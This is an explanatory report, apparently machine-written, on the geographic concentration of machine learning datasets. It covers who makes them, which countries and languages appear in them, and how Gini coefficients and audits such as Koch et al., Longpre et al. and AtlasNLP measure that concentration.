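# Where machine learning datasets come from, and whether institutions outside the West can build alternatives

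## What does it mean for a dataset to come from a country, and how is concentration measured?

A machine learning system is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by its builders. To make one that tells cats from dogs, builders collect many photographs labelled "cat" or "dog", and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts the program's internal numbers until its guesses mostly match the labels. The collection of examples is called a dataset. Datasets can hold text, speech, images or video, and people often have to annotate, or label, the raw material before it is useful, for example by naming the object in each picture. What a system can do depends heavily on what its datasets contain. People at universities and companies in the United States and Western Europe decide the contents of most widely used datasets, though China is a growing exception.

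Datasets also serve as tests. A benchmark is a dataset with an agreed scoring method, which lets researchers compare systems by a number. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes one that a group at Stanford and other American universities ran as a yearly public contest from 2010 to 2017. The organisers released more than a million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 kinds of object or scene, and a second set whose labels they withheld. Entrants trained their programs on the first set, ran them on the second and sent the guesses to a server for marking. A photograph counted as correct if the true label was among the program's five best guesses. The error rate on that measure fell from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016, according to *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017), the slides that marked the end of the series.

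Those figures cover only 1,000 categories and one stock of photographs, but people read them as figures about computer vision. This happens gradually. A dataset appears that is larger or cleaner than its rivals, researchers report a score on it because the last paper did, and eventually a method without that score looks unproven. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, call this institutionalisation. A research community that settles on a benchmark has implicitly accepted its contents as a fair stand-in for the task. Koch and colleagues also see advantages in this, since researchers can compare methods quickly using a single number, and laboratories that could never afford to build the dataset can still compete on it.

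A benchmark may not measure what its name suggests. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. The accuracy score on BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, ranked the models more as tests of reasoning did than as other tests of bias did. Geography can create a similar mismatch. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) gives the example of a test that supposedly measures factual knowledge of the world but asks mostly about the West. The score misleads anyone who relies on it and rewards developers whose systems have the same slant.

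Raji and colleagues, quoted in the review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), go further and call the label "general purpose" "ultimately dangerous and deceptive" for any benchmark. Their criticism is about benchmark scores, but the contest's photographs were also used as training material for other tasks. According to Li and Deng, most work in the field in 2017 still used them to give systems a first round of training before the real task.

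### Five senses of origin

A dataset can be called American in at least five senses: its makers work at an American institution, its pictures or sentences come from America, its annotators live there, American money paid for it, or an American organisation hosts the files and sets the conditions of use. ImageNet, the larger collection from which the contest took its categories and training photographs, is American in some of these senses but not others.

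ImageNet's makers are easy to locate. Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) introduced the dataset in *ImageNet*, and all six of them worked in the computer science department at Princeton.

The content is harder to assign to a country. The team took its categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into sets of synonyms. Princeton University's *In the hallways of Princeton, a fascination with the human mind* recounts that the psychologist George Miller began building WordNet in 1985. The team sent each noun's synonyms to image search engines; a project poster, ImageNet (2009), lists Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr. They also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian to find more images, and collected more than 10,000 candidate pictures per category. The photographs could come from anywhere the search engines reached, but the categories came from an English-language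 database, and translating the queries did not change them.

Only about one in ten search results showed the right thing, so people had to check them all. The team first planned to hire undergraduates, but dropped the plan after calculating that the work would take about 19 years without a break. Li and Deng reproduce the calculation, which assumes 40,000 categories, 10,000 candidate pictures per category, three checkers per picture and a rate of two pictures a second. The team turned instead to Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where workers read a definition and marked the pictures that fitted it. Several workers voted on each picture, with more votes for difficult categories ("Burmese cat" needs more than "cat"). About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part between 2007 and 2010. By August 2014 the collection held 14.2 million pictures in 21,841 categories.

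The figure of 167 countries doesn't show how the work was divided among them. The choice of platform doesn't show where annotators live either. *Visual Genome* (2016), another American image dataset, used the same marketplace and more than 33,000 workers, 93% of whom were in the United States.

Deng and colleagues thank the US National Science Foundation, Google, Intel, Microsoft and Yahoo for funding. In this case the makers and funders share a country, but that isn't always so, and the funder can matter even when they do. The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, with money from OpenAI. Branford and Kraft recount that the two kept the arrangement quiet until OpenAI announced a new model with a FrontierMath score. A table of makers' countries would not show these funding arrangements.

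Last, a dataset can come from a country in the sense that institutions there control its files. ImageNet's terms of access allow only non-commercial research and teaching, place disputes under New Jersey law, and let Princeton and Stanford end a researcher's access at any time. The project does not own the copyright to the photographs, according to its download page. Two American universities therefore control access to a collection of pictures from the whole web, with labels from 167 countries.

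Studies of where datasets come from nearly always use the makers' institution, mostly because authors list their affiliations on the first page, while few state which country their data describes. *AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) extracted 13,462 records of new or extended datasets from the main archive of research papers on language processing. It identified the producer country, meaning the country of the makers' institution, for 98.2% of the records. It found explicit evidence of the represented country, meaning the one whose people, places or texts the dataset contains, for only 18.2%. The two can differ. Where both were known, 75% of the records about China had a Chinese institution among the makers, while 14% of the records about Russia had a Russian one.

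Counting datasets by their makers' institution still requires a rule for choosing the institution and its country. In *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) credit every institution that the authors list and place each one where it has its headquarters. This rule assigns SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, to Stanford rather than Wikipedia, and it would count a dataset from an American company's laboratory in Bangalore as American. Koch and colleagues use only the last author's institution. They would count a paper with four authors in Nairobi and a fifth, named last, in Boston as American, while Longpre and colleagues would count it as both Kenyan and American. Neither rule tracks nationality, so a Nigerian researcher at the University of Michigan adds to the American total.

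### Where the West ends

In this report, the West means North America, Western and Central Europe, Australia and New Zealand. The definition is a convenience, and several of the countries that matter most for datasets are hard to classify under it.

Japan and South Korea fall outside the West, but both are rich, have strong universities and large technology companies, and can pay for datasets that Ghana or Bolivia cannot. A success "outside the West" may therefore be a success in a rich country such as South Korea. Israel also falls outside, despite its close research ties with the United States and Europe. Russia spans Europe and Asia, and Longpre and colleagues group its institutions with Asia, though many readers would look for them under Europe.

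China is the most awkward case because it is outside the West and also one of the largest producers of datasets. A fall in the Western share may be due to China's growth alone, with no gain in Africa or South America.

Individual institutions can be just as hard to assign to a country. Koch and colleagues describe the leading makers of datasets as "primarily Western". The qualifier is needed because a list in their appendix includes the Chinese University of Hong Kong, as well as the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, which is in the United States but named after a Japanese carmaker.

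### The Gini coefficient

Once every dataset has a country, a study needs a number for how unevenly the datasets fall. The usual choice is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. It runs from 0, where all shares are equal, to 1, where one holder has everything. If $x_i$ is the amount that holder $i$ has, $n$ the number of holders and $\bar{x}$ the mean amount, then

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\bar{x}}$$

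In words: take every pair of holders, note the gap between them, average the gaps, and divide by twice the mean.

Suppose the papers in some field use five datasets 80, 10, 5, 3 and 2 times, for a total of 100 uses and a mean of 20 per dataset. The gaps between the first dataset and the other four are 70, 75, 77 and 78, which add up to 300. The gaps among those four are 5, 7, 8, 2, 3 and 1, which add up to 26. The formula counts each pair in both directions, so the numerator is 2 × 326 = 652. The denominator is 2 × 5² × 20 = 1,000, so G = 0.652.

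This figure comes out too low when there are few holders. The largest possible value with $n$ holders is $(n-1)/n$, so the formula would have given 0.8 instead of 1 if a single dataset had received all 100 uses. Koch and colleagues therefore multiply by $n/(n-1)$, which is 5/4 for five datasets and gives a corrected figure of 0.815. For comparison, they quote World Bank figures for income of about 0.25 in Slovenia, 0.41 in the United States and 0.63 in South Africa. As a check, they also used Pielou evenness, a measure from ecology that is 1 when shares are equal and lower when they are more concentrated. The five datasets above score 0.46 on it. Koch and colleagues found the same trends with both measures.

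The coefficient G measures only concentration, so it would stay the same if Nigeria and the United States swapped totals. Evidence of Western dominance has to come from the countries' individual shares.

G also depends heavily on whether a study includes countries that make no datasets. If five countries make equal numbers of datasets and the study leaves out the rest, G is 0. If it includes the other 192 of the 197 countries on Nwatu and colleagues' list, each with zero datasets, G is 0.97.

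The number of countries that make any datasets at all, a popular sign of progress, can rise while concentration stays the same. If six countries have 80, 10, 5, 3, 2 and 0 datasets, G is 0.71 before correction. If the sixth country then makes its first dataset and the leader goes from 80 to 93, the number of producer countries rises from five to six, but G is still 0.71 because the two changes cancel out. Longpre and colleagues found much the same in real data, with more countries each year and no significant change in the coefficient.

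We still have to decide what $x$ should be. If one country publishes forty speech datasets of ten hours each, a second publishes one archive of 100,000 hours, and a third publishes a single fifty-hour test set on which a thousand papers report a score, then the first leads by number of datasets, the second by volume, and the third by use. Real rankings also depend on the measure. In Longpre and colleagues' audit, Asian institutions account for 39% of all hours of speech, mainly because of YODAS, a very large collection from YouTube, though YODAS would be just one of 95 in a count of datasets.

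The main studies count different things. Koch and colleagues count how often papers use a dataset. Longpre and colleagues count datasets, hours, and tokens, the word fragments into which language models split text. Nwatu and colleagues count records, so a tiny corpus counts as much as a huge one. Coefficients from different studies are therefore not directly comparable. Frequency of use is probably the closest of these measures to influence, but it is also the hardest to observe. Published papers name the datasets behind their results, but companies often do not disclose what they train on, and Longpre and colleagues list how little they could see of actual use among the limits of their audit.

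## Which institutions and countries make the datasets that researchers use?

Koch and colleagues made the most direct attempt to count how often researchers use datasets. They worked from Papers With Code, an online catalogue run by researchers at Facebook. Volunteers recorded which datasets a paper had used, and a program searched new papers for more. The catalogue held 4,384 datasets and 60,647 papers when Koch's team downloaded all of it in June 2021.

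The program linked a paper to any dataset whose name appeared in it several times, so a paper that only criticised ImageNet could count as a user. Koch and colleagues kept a use only if the paper and the dataset had a task in common, such as object recognition. They also dropped datasets that only their makers had used. Some of the most popular datasets had no task label, so two of the team labelled the 90 most used of these by hand and dropped the other 550, which made up about 10% of uses. They then used a database of researchers' affiliations to credit each dataset's uses to its last author's institution. After these steps, 43,140 uses of 1,933 datasets in 26,535 papers remained, or about 22 uses per dataset.

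Twelve institutions made the datasets behind more than half of the dataset uses studied. The comparison covered roughly 400 institutions, Koch said in an AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022). The Gini coefficient across institutions was above 0.80 in recent years.

A coefficient above 0.80 means that uses were also very uneven among the institutions outside the top twelve. If 12 of 400 institutions shared half of the uses equally, and the other 388 shared the rest equally, the coefficient would be only 0.47 (the larger group's 97% share of institutions minus its 50% share of uses). The comparison is rough, because the coefficients are yearly and the twelve institutions' share covers the whole catalogue.

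### Who the leading institutions are

The 2022 Internet Health Report from Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, places the twelve in the United States, Germany and Hong Kong. Hong Kong is the only location outside the West. Mozilla also writes that more than half of the datasets, rather than more than half of dataset uses, came from the twelve, which is a much stronger claim. Half of 1,933 datasets would be about 80 for each institution, but Koch told AIhub that the leaders mostly got their uses from one or two datasets.

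Koch and colleagues also ran a looser count that did not require a shared task. Only nine institutions accounted for more than half of the 78,289 uses it covered. From most uses to fewest, they were Princeton, Stanford, Microsoft, AT&T, Germany's Max Planck Society, the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Google, New York University and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago.

A few datasets account for most of that list. Only eight datasets in the catalogue were used more than 500 times, and seven of them have a last author at one of the nine institutions. Another 3,760 datasets appeared in fewer than five papers.

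| Dataset | Contents | Last author's institution |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Labelled photographs | Princeton |
| SQuAD | Questions about Wikipedia articles | Stanford |
| COCO | Photographs of everyday scenes with each object outlined | Microsoft |
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | AT&T |
| Cityscapes | Street scenes, mostly from German cities | Max Planck Society |
| CelebA | Photographs of celebrities | Chinese University of Hong Kong |
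| KITTI | Recordings from a car driving around Karlsruhe | Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago |

The eighth is the Penn Treebank, a University of Pennsylvania corpus of English sentences with their grammar marked. Hong Kong's place on the list is probably due largely to one collection of celebrity photographs.

KITTI is named after the two institutions that made it, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. Two of the three people who wrote the paper introducing it worked in Karlsruhe, but the last-author rule credits every use of the dataset to Chicago. A first-author rule would credit Germany instead. Changes of this kind mostly move datasets between American and German institutions, and no reasonable rule would move any of the seven to Africa, South Asia or South America.

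The age of the datasets is a more serious limitation. AT&T came fourth in 2021 largely because researchers were still using MNIST, which dates from the 1990s. A dataset from 2019 had only about two years to collect uses before Koch and colleagues downloaded the catalogue. Such a count reflects choices that researchers made long ago and puts any country that started late, including China, at a disadvantage.

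The catalogue also had gaps. Koch and colleagues checked it against 46,774 papers from ten leading conferences between 2015 and 2020 and found that it contained 58.9% of them. Those papers had received 89.3% of all the citations, so the missing ones were mostly rarely cited. Coverage rose from 38.9% of the papers from 2015 to 68.8% of those from 2020. The catalogue therefore seems to cover the well-known part of the field fairly well, but the check didn't include papers outside those ten conferences, such as work in regional workshops or in journals published in Chinese or Portuguese, where researchers may be more likely to use local datasets. The check also doesn't show whether the catalogue recorded all the datasets that a listed paper had used.

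I would therefore trust the finding that a few institutions dominated international research up to 2020 more than the exact figure of twelve.

### Nearly 4,000 datasets by continent

Longpre and colleagues counted datasets rather than how often researchers used them. They audited 3,916 public datasets from 1990 to 2024, made by 659 organisations in 67 countries. Of the datasets, 3,717 contain text, 95 speech and 104 video.

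Longpre and colleagues chose datasets differently for each medium. The text datasets are for post-training, in which developers take a language model that has already learned from a huge amount of raw text and teach it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. The team took these datasets from lists of popular downloads, surveys, and regional catalogues for Southeast Asia, the Arab world and India. The speech datasets are for turning speech into text, and the team added some for languages that their first searches had missed. A video dataset had to be published, highly cited or downloaded more than 100 times.

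The table shows each continent's percentage share of dataset makers, first by number of datasets and then by volume (tokens of text, hours of speech or video).

| Measure | Medium | Africa | Asia | Europe | North America | Oceania | South America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Text | 0.3 | 13.4 | 24.0 | 61.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Number | Speech | 3.6 | 35.7 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Number | Video | 0.0 | 25.2 | 24.4 | 48.0 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
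| Volume | Text | 0.0 | 6.1 | 55.4 | 38.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Volume | Speech | 0.1 | 38.8 | 18.8 | 42.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Volume | Video | 0.0 | 23.1 | 22.0 | 38.2 | 16.7 | 0.1 |

Africa and South America have roughly a quarter of the world's people, but together they made about one in 200 of the text datasets. Africa has a larger share of the speech datasets, at 3.6%, but these contain only about 0.1% of the hours, or roughly 800 of 775,000. Longpre and colleagues sought out datasets in neglected languages, so a sample based on popularity alone would probably have put Africa's share lower.

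Asia's position is much stronger. Asian institutions made more of the speech datasets than institutions on any other continent did, and about a quarter of the video datasets. Longpre and colleagues attribute much of this to dataset makers in China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia.

The volume figures depend on a few very large datasets. YODAS, a collection from YouTube, supplies most of Asia's hours of speech. Researchers at two universities in Tokyo and at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh made it, so it is partly American. Oceania's 16.7% of video hours must come from about one dataset, because the region made only 0.8% of the 104 video datasets. Europe made far fewer text datasets than North America, but they contain more tokens, so the average European dataset was nearly four times as long.

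### Has the concentration changed?

Longpre and colleagues calculated Gini coefficients across countries of 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video. They found no statistically significant change in any of the three since 2013, though video became slightly more equal.

The lower figure for video may reflect how the coefficient treats countries with no datasets rather than a more equal distribution. Makers of video datasets came from only 23 countries, compared with 29 for speech and 60 for text. If the calculation had included all 197 countries on Nwatu and colleagues' list, the coefficient for video would have been at least 0.88, even if the 23 countries had contributed equally. Longpre and colleagues must therefore have left out most of the countries with no datasets.

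Suppose they included only the $k$ countries that had made a dataset in the medium concerned, and got a coefficient of $G$. Adding the missing countries, for a total of $n$, gives

$$G' = 1 - \frac{k}{n}(1 - G)$$

For video this is 1 − (23/197) × 0.26, or 0.97, and for text and speech it is 0.98. On that assumption, the three media are almost equally concentrated when every country is included, and video looks more equal only because fewer countries take part.

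The audit is good evidence against a large improvement by 2024, but it can't rule out a small one, or one that began in the last year or two of the period. Each year's coefficient covers all the datasets made up to that year, so older datasets hold it steady even when the new ones come from different places. And with only about 100 datasets each for speech and video, a real but modest shift could easily fail a test of significance.

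### How much depends on the rules

Longpre and colleagues assign each dataset to the country where the organisation that made it has its headquarters. This favours the United States, because many American companies have laboratories abroad. The effect should be largest in text, where companies and non-profit groups make most of the datasets. A university is usually in the same country as its staff, so the rule matters less for academic datasets, and universities and other academic organisations account for 16% of the recorded releases in text, compared with 47% in speech and 71% in video.

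Consortia are hard to count by country. Longpre and colleagues recorded BigScience, a volunteer project with members in many countries, as international, and Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, as continental. Their table has no column for international groups, so it presumably leaves out BigScience's datasets. Masakhane's datasets can count toward Africa's total but not toward Kenya's or Nigeria's. Koch and colleagues' rule represents such projects even less well, because it assigns a dataset with makers in twenty countries entirely to the last author's institution.

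The audit's text collection includes only post-training data, so it leaves out the much larger bodies of raw text from which language models first learn. The audit also omits images and private datasets. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that companies may be filling some of the gaps with data they do not publish. If a Chinese or Indian company pays for a large speech collection and keeps it private, the country's share in the audit doesn't change. The same is true of an American company, so it is hard to say which way the omission skews the result.

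Datasets made outside the United States can still depend on American companies. About 69% of the speech and 71% of the video in the audit came from YouTube, which Google owns and whose terms forbid outsiders to collect its videos automatically. Developers also increasingly use one language model to write training text for another, and the five models they used most often for this were all American, four of them from OpenAI. A team in Jakarta that generates its examples with GPT-4 counts as an Indonesian producer even though its data comes from an American company's model.

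None of these objections comes close to accounting for the figures for Africa and South America. They matter more for Asia, whose share ranges from 6% to 39% depending on the medium and the measure.

### Individual fields

Individual fields can differ greatly from the overall totals. The datasets used in face recognition, for example, were already less Western in 2021 than those in the overall ranking. Eight datasets accounted for 72.3% of uses in face recognition, according to Koch's 2023 summary of the study. Four of the eight, including CASIA-WebFace from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, received funding only from companies, the US military or the Chinese government.

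Datasets of medical scans are harder to build because hospitals must first release their patients' images. *State of Abdominal CT Datasets* (Danaei, Dehghanian et al., 2025) reviews 46 public collections of abdominal CT scans, the cross-sectional X-ray images that doctors use to find tumours and injuries. It attributes 75.3% of them to North America and Europe. The United States has 21%, and China and France have 9% each. Most of Africa, South Asia and the Middle East is absent.

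These percentages are based on where hospitals took the scans, which is not always where the datasets' makers worked. They may also understate the American role. Danaei and colleagues list 36 collections with a known country. Of these, 20 include American scans, and 15 of those 20 contain only American scans. The 21% figure probably splits credit for each collection among all the countries that contributed to it.

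Poorer countries are less well represented than a list of their names suggests. Morocco, Chile, Thailand and Bosnia appear in only two of the 46 collections: a set of injury scans from 23 hospitals, assembled by the Radiological Society of North America, and a larger collection that reuses it. Reuse is common in this field. The 46 collections contain 50,256 scans, only 20,559 of them distinct.

China's contribution is more independent. At least five of the collections, all dating from 2022 or 2023, consist entirely of scans from Chinese hospitals. The earlier single-country collections on the list came from the United States, France, the Netherlands and Turkey.

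In research on cities, China is already at the top. *Paper2Data* (You, Piao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find every urban dataset mentioned in 15,726 articles from Nature and its sister journals between 2016 and 2025, producing 65,632 records on subjects such as transport, housing and air quality. China and the United States dominate these records, followed by India, several countries in Western Europe, and Australia.

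You et al. tested the method on 54 papers that two experts had also read, and it found about 89% of the datasets the experts had listed. It was also good at identifying the place a dataset covered, so the model's mistakes probably don't explain the ranking. But the ranking is of places studied, so an American team that analyses satellite images of Shanghai adds to China's total. Populous countries also tend to have more records, which favours China and India. The study is better evidence that researchers have plenty of data about Chinese cities than that Chinese institutions made it.

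### What Hugging Face can show

Most of these counts stop in 2024 or earlier, and many more datasets have been published since. The main place to publish them is Hugging Face, an American company's website where anyone can share models and datasets. Hugging Face (2026) reports that the site had more than 500,000 public datasets in 2025, and AI World's *Hugging Face reaches 1 million datasets on their platform* (2026) reports that it passed one million in May 2026. Longpre and colleagues' audit, the largest of its kind, covers a number of datasets equal to less than half a per cent of that total.

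Much of the growth is in robotics. Hugging Face counted 1,145 robotics datasets in 2024 and 26,991 in 2025, when the next largest category, text generation, had about 5,000. According to AI World, the most widely adopted open robotics datasets also come from an American company, the chipmaker NVIDIA, and those it produced in 2025 had more than nine million downloads.

China accounted for 41% of model downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, more than any other country, including the United States. This figure is often quoted as China's share of the whole site, but it can't be used to estimate China's share of datasets, because a company can publish a model without releasing its training data. Hugging Face gives no comparable breakdown of datasets by country. It reports that people mostly use models and datasets in the regions where they were made, which suggests there may be several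 regional markets that worldwide totals don't show.

Likes on the site are spread over many more makers than the uses in Koch and colleagues' catalogue are. The 50 datasets with the most likes came from 45 developers, according to AI World's *What are the most popular open datasets?* (2025). However, people can like a dataset without training or testing a system on it, and the number of developers doesn't show how many countries they come from.

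Counting datasets by country would take a great deal of work. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that tracks AI policy, records each dataset's author, description, number of downloads, language and task, but not its country, according to its method note *Hugging Face*. Someone would have to trace the account behind each dataset, and many accounts belong to individuals or to groups not based in any one country. Researchers have done this tracing for models, and found that models from such accounts receive about half of all downloads.

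## Which countries and languages appear inside the datasets?

Researchers usually have to use clues such as web addresses, captions and the names in a text to infer which countries appear in a dataset. Counts of dataset makers don't show this.

In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) examined which countries the photographs in ImageNet and Open Images came from. Open Images is a collection of about nine million photographs that Google released in 2016, and the researchers could identify the country for about two million of them. The United States accounted for 32% of those, and six countries in North America and Europe for 60%. They could locate a smaller share of ImageNet's pictures, and about 45% of those came from the United States, even though ImageNet's team had also searched in four languages other than English. China and India have more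 than a third of the world's people but together supplied only about 3% of the located pictures in each collection.

Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that the photographs with a known country may not be typical of the rest, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. For a third of Open Images to be from China and India, about 42% of the seven million photographs with no known country would have to come from there.

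Text rarely comes with a location, so in *Dataset Geography*, Faisal, Wang and Anastasopoulos (2022) used software to find the names in a dataset and link each one to a country. They then calculated what share of the names belonged to countries where people speak the dataset's language. On their project website, GMU NLP's *Dataset Maps*, the share is 80% for Natural Questions, a set of questions in English, and 63% for SQuAD. It is only 25% for the Amharic part of MasakhaNER, a dataset of African-language news from the Masakhane network, and 21% for the Hausa part.

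The measure itself probably causes some of this difference. People speak English in dozens of countries, so a name in an English text is more likely to count as local. Hausa speakers live mainly in Nigeria and Niger, so names in Hausa coverage of foreign affairs are less likely to count.

Faisal and colleagues also tested whether population, GDP or geographic distance could predict how often each country appears. For the Hausa text, population alone explains 27% of the variation, GDP 25% and distance 6%. Because their effects overlap, the three together explain only 33%, leaving two-thirds unexplained. Population is also a weak guide to online text in general. In *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora*, Dunn and Adams (2020) compared the amount of text from each country with its population and found a correlation of 0.49 for web pages and 0.60 for social media, where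 1 is a perfect match.

### Locating pictures by their captions

Developers train image generators on huge numbers of captioned pictures from the web. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) studied three widely used collections with English captions: Re-LAION2B-en, DataComp1B and CC12M. The first two come from Common Crawl, a free public archive of billions of web pages, and Google collected the third with its own software.

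Basu's team picked 20 common things, such as houses, roads, kitchens and flags, and sampled up to a million captions mentioning each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, picked out any place name in a caption. A program then looked up the ten closest matches in GeoNames, a database of the world's place names, and the model used these to choose a country. The lookup helps with names such as Cambridge, which could be in Britain or the United States. Finally, an image classifier discarded pictures that didn't show the thing mentioned, since a caption with the word "house" may belong to a picture of the people inside.

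The team tested the country assignments on 5,000 captions they had labelled by hand. When the method assigned a country, it was right 91% of the time, and it found 93% of the countries in the hand labels. It did about as well on sentences about ten countries with small economies, including Botswana, Tajikistan and Kiribati, so a failure to recognise such places probably doesn't explain the results.

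Among captions that name a place, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada account for 48.0%, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. Twelve countries are in the top 15 of all three collections, and each collection's top 15 account for 71% to 77% of those captions. Combining the collections therefore mostly adds pictures from much the same countries.

Countries with larger economies tend to appear in more captions. Across the three collections, the correlation between a country's GDP and its number of captions is 0.82. In Re-LAION2B-en, the number of captions correlates only weakly with population (0.26) and GDP per person (0.22).

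A large economy also has more cars and roads to photograph. Basu and colleagues therefore compared the pictures of eight of the 20 things with statistics on where those things are. For example, they counted a country as under-represented if its share of the car pictures was less than two-thirds of its share of the world's cars. On average, about a third of countries were under-represented. The United States was consistently over-represented, while Cambodia, Zimbabwe and Haiti were often under-represented. Some of the statistics are crude measures, such as average elevation for mountains.

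Countries with more pictures in a dataset don't always have more varied ones. Norway appears more often than Mexico in Re-LAION2B-en, but its pictures are less varied and mostly show mountains, other scenery and bridges.

The main weakness of the method is that 55% to 58% of the captions name no place. In Re-LAION2B-en, the share is 17% for hotel captions but 85% for living-room captions, so the evidence about the insides of people's homes is quite limited.

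Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, provide a useful check on Basu and colleagues' results, because they used a simpler method and two of their five image collections are the same. They matched the text against a list of countries, nationalities and cities. In DataComp1B, they attribute 13.6% of the records they could locate to the United States, which seems low next to Basu and colleagues' 33.6% for North America. In CC12M, they rank Iceland first, just ahead of the United States. This is hard to believe and probably a matching error, since Basu and colleagues found the United States and the United Kingdom at the top of the same collection.

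The two studies agree much better on the overall pattern, which is therefore more reliable than the percentage for any one country. Europe, North America and Oceania together account for 61% to 77% of the located records in Nayeem and Rafiei's five collections, and 72% to 78% in Basu and colleagues' three. In both studies, GDP is the best single predictor of how well a country is represented.

Text benchmarks can also favour a country without naming it. Nayeem and Rafiei searched 11 English benchmarks for spellings, date and time formats, and units that differ between countries, and American forms made up between 62% and 94% of the matches. With spelling left out, American forms were still the majority in eight of the 11. The exceptions include a science test and a set of medical exam questions, presumably because scientists and doctors use metric units. These conventions can affect scores.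 When Nayeem and Rafiei rewrote correct answers to DROP, a reading test, in other valid forms, the test's strictest official scoring rule accepted only a third of them, though the margin of error was wide.

### More than 13,000 language datasets

AtlasNLP, a collection of 13,462 dataset records by Nwatu and colleagues, is the broadest attempt to identify the countries in language datasets. The team started with all 119,963 entries from 1952 to 2025 in the ACL Anthology, the paper archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They used a small language model to select 20,277 papers whose titles and abstracts seemed to propose a dataset. They then used GPT-4o-mini to extract each dataset's task, language and country from the full papers, with short quotations as evidence. The extraction succeeded for 18,035 papers.

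People checked 400 of the records in the first results and judged that 112 didn't qualify as new or extended datasets and that 187 had the wrong represented country. The model had often inferred the country from the authors' university. It labelled one dataset American because its makers worked at the University of Pittsburgh, although the paper described the participants only as native English speakers.

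Nwatu and colleagues tightened the rules and ran a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini, over all 18,035 papers. A country now counted as explicit only if the paper connected it to the dataset's content, participants, sources or intended population. The revision removed 177 of the 187 errors. It also cut the collection to its final size, mostly by dropping papers that had only reused an existing dataset.

The team compared the revised method's results with a separate catalogue compiled by hand. About 95% of the countries the method assigned were correct, but it assigned a country to only 87 of the 181 datasets for which the catalogue had explicit evidence.

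The 2,447 records with an explicit country contain 4,421 links to countries, since one dataset can cover several. The United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and Germany account for 36.4% of these links. Of the 197 countries on the list, 121 have ten or fewer links, including 39 that have none. High-income countries have far more links than others, and countries with more universities also tend to have more.

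Coverage is even thinner when broken down by task. Nwatu and colleagues sorted the datasets into 30 tasks, such as translation, summarisation and question answering, which gives 5,910 combinations of country and task, and 79.2% of these have no dataset. Even if the 4,421 links were distributed at random, about 47% of the combinations would be empty. The actual figure is much higher because the links are concentrated in certain countries and tasks. The United States and China each have datasets for 27 of the 30 tasks. Among countries with at least ten records, the median country has datasets for 11 tasks, and a typical country has more than half of its records in three tasks.

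### Who makes the datasets about each country?

Nwatu and colleagues knew both the represented country and the producer country for 2,396 records. They paired each producer country with each represented country, so a dataset about Kenya and Nigeria by institutions in Kenya, Britain and the United States yields six pairs. American institutions account for 21.3% of the 6,533 pairs, and the ten largest producer countries account for 61%.

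These figures cover only datasets whose represented country is documented. The American share of all language datasets is probably higher than 21.3%, because papers about English datasets often don't state a country, and American institutions make many such datasets.

The team then used two measures of how far countries represent themselves. Let $r_i$ be the number of records about country $i$, $p_i$ the number of pairs in which country $i$ is the producer, and $b_i$ the number of records about country $i$ that have at least one maker there. Then

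$$\text{content self-representation} = \frac{b_i}{r_i}, \qquad \text{producer self-representation} = \frac{b_i}{p_i}$$

Content self-representation is the share of datasets about a country that involve a local institution, and producer self-representation is the share of datasets made by a country's institutions that are about that country. For example, 8 of the 37 records about Nigeria have a Nigerian institution among the makers, so its content self-representation is 8/37, or 0.216. Nigerian institutions appear in 29 pairs, so its producer self-representation is 8/29, or 0.276.

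| Country | Records about it | Content self-representation | Pairs as producer | Producer self-representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 620 | 0.597 | 1,394 | 0.265 |
| China | 364 | 0.747 | 442 | 0.615 |
| India | 227 | 0.537 | 238 | 0.513 |
| Brazil | 70 | 0.386 | 45 | 0.600 |
| Egypt | 55 | 0.109 | 52 | 0.115 |
| Nigeria | 37 | 0.216 | 29 | 0.276 |

Most datasets about China and India involve a local institution, and most of the datasets these institutions work on are about their own country. Egypt is at the other extreme, with a local institution involved in only 6 of its 55 records. One likely reason is that many Arabic datasets cover several countries, so teams elsewhere in the region or in the West can include Egypt without an Egyptian partner.

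In 39 of the 62 countries with enough data to compare, most datasets about the country have no local institution among their makers, even though a single local co-author is enough for a dataset to count as partly local. But the measure ignores researchers' nationality, and the numbers for many countries are small enough that a few datasets can change the result. For example, two more datasets with Nigerian partners would raise Nigeria's figure from 0.216 to 0.256.

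Foreign production doesn't necessarily mean that a country is neglected. About 250 of the 620 records about the United States are for datasets made without an American institution, perhaps because American text is plentiful and researchers everywhere use it. But the United States also has about 370 datasets with a local maker, compared with eight for Nigeria.

### Undocumented does not mean absent

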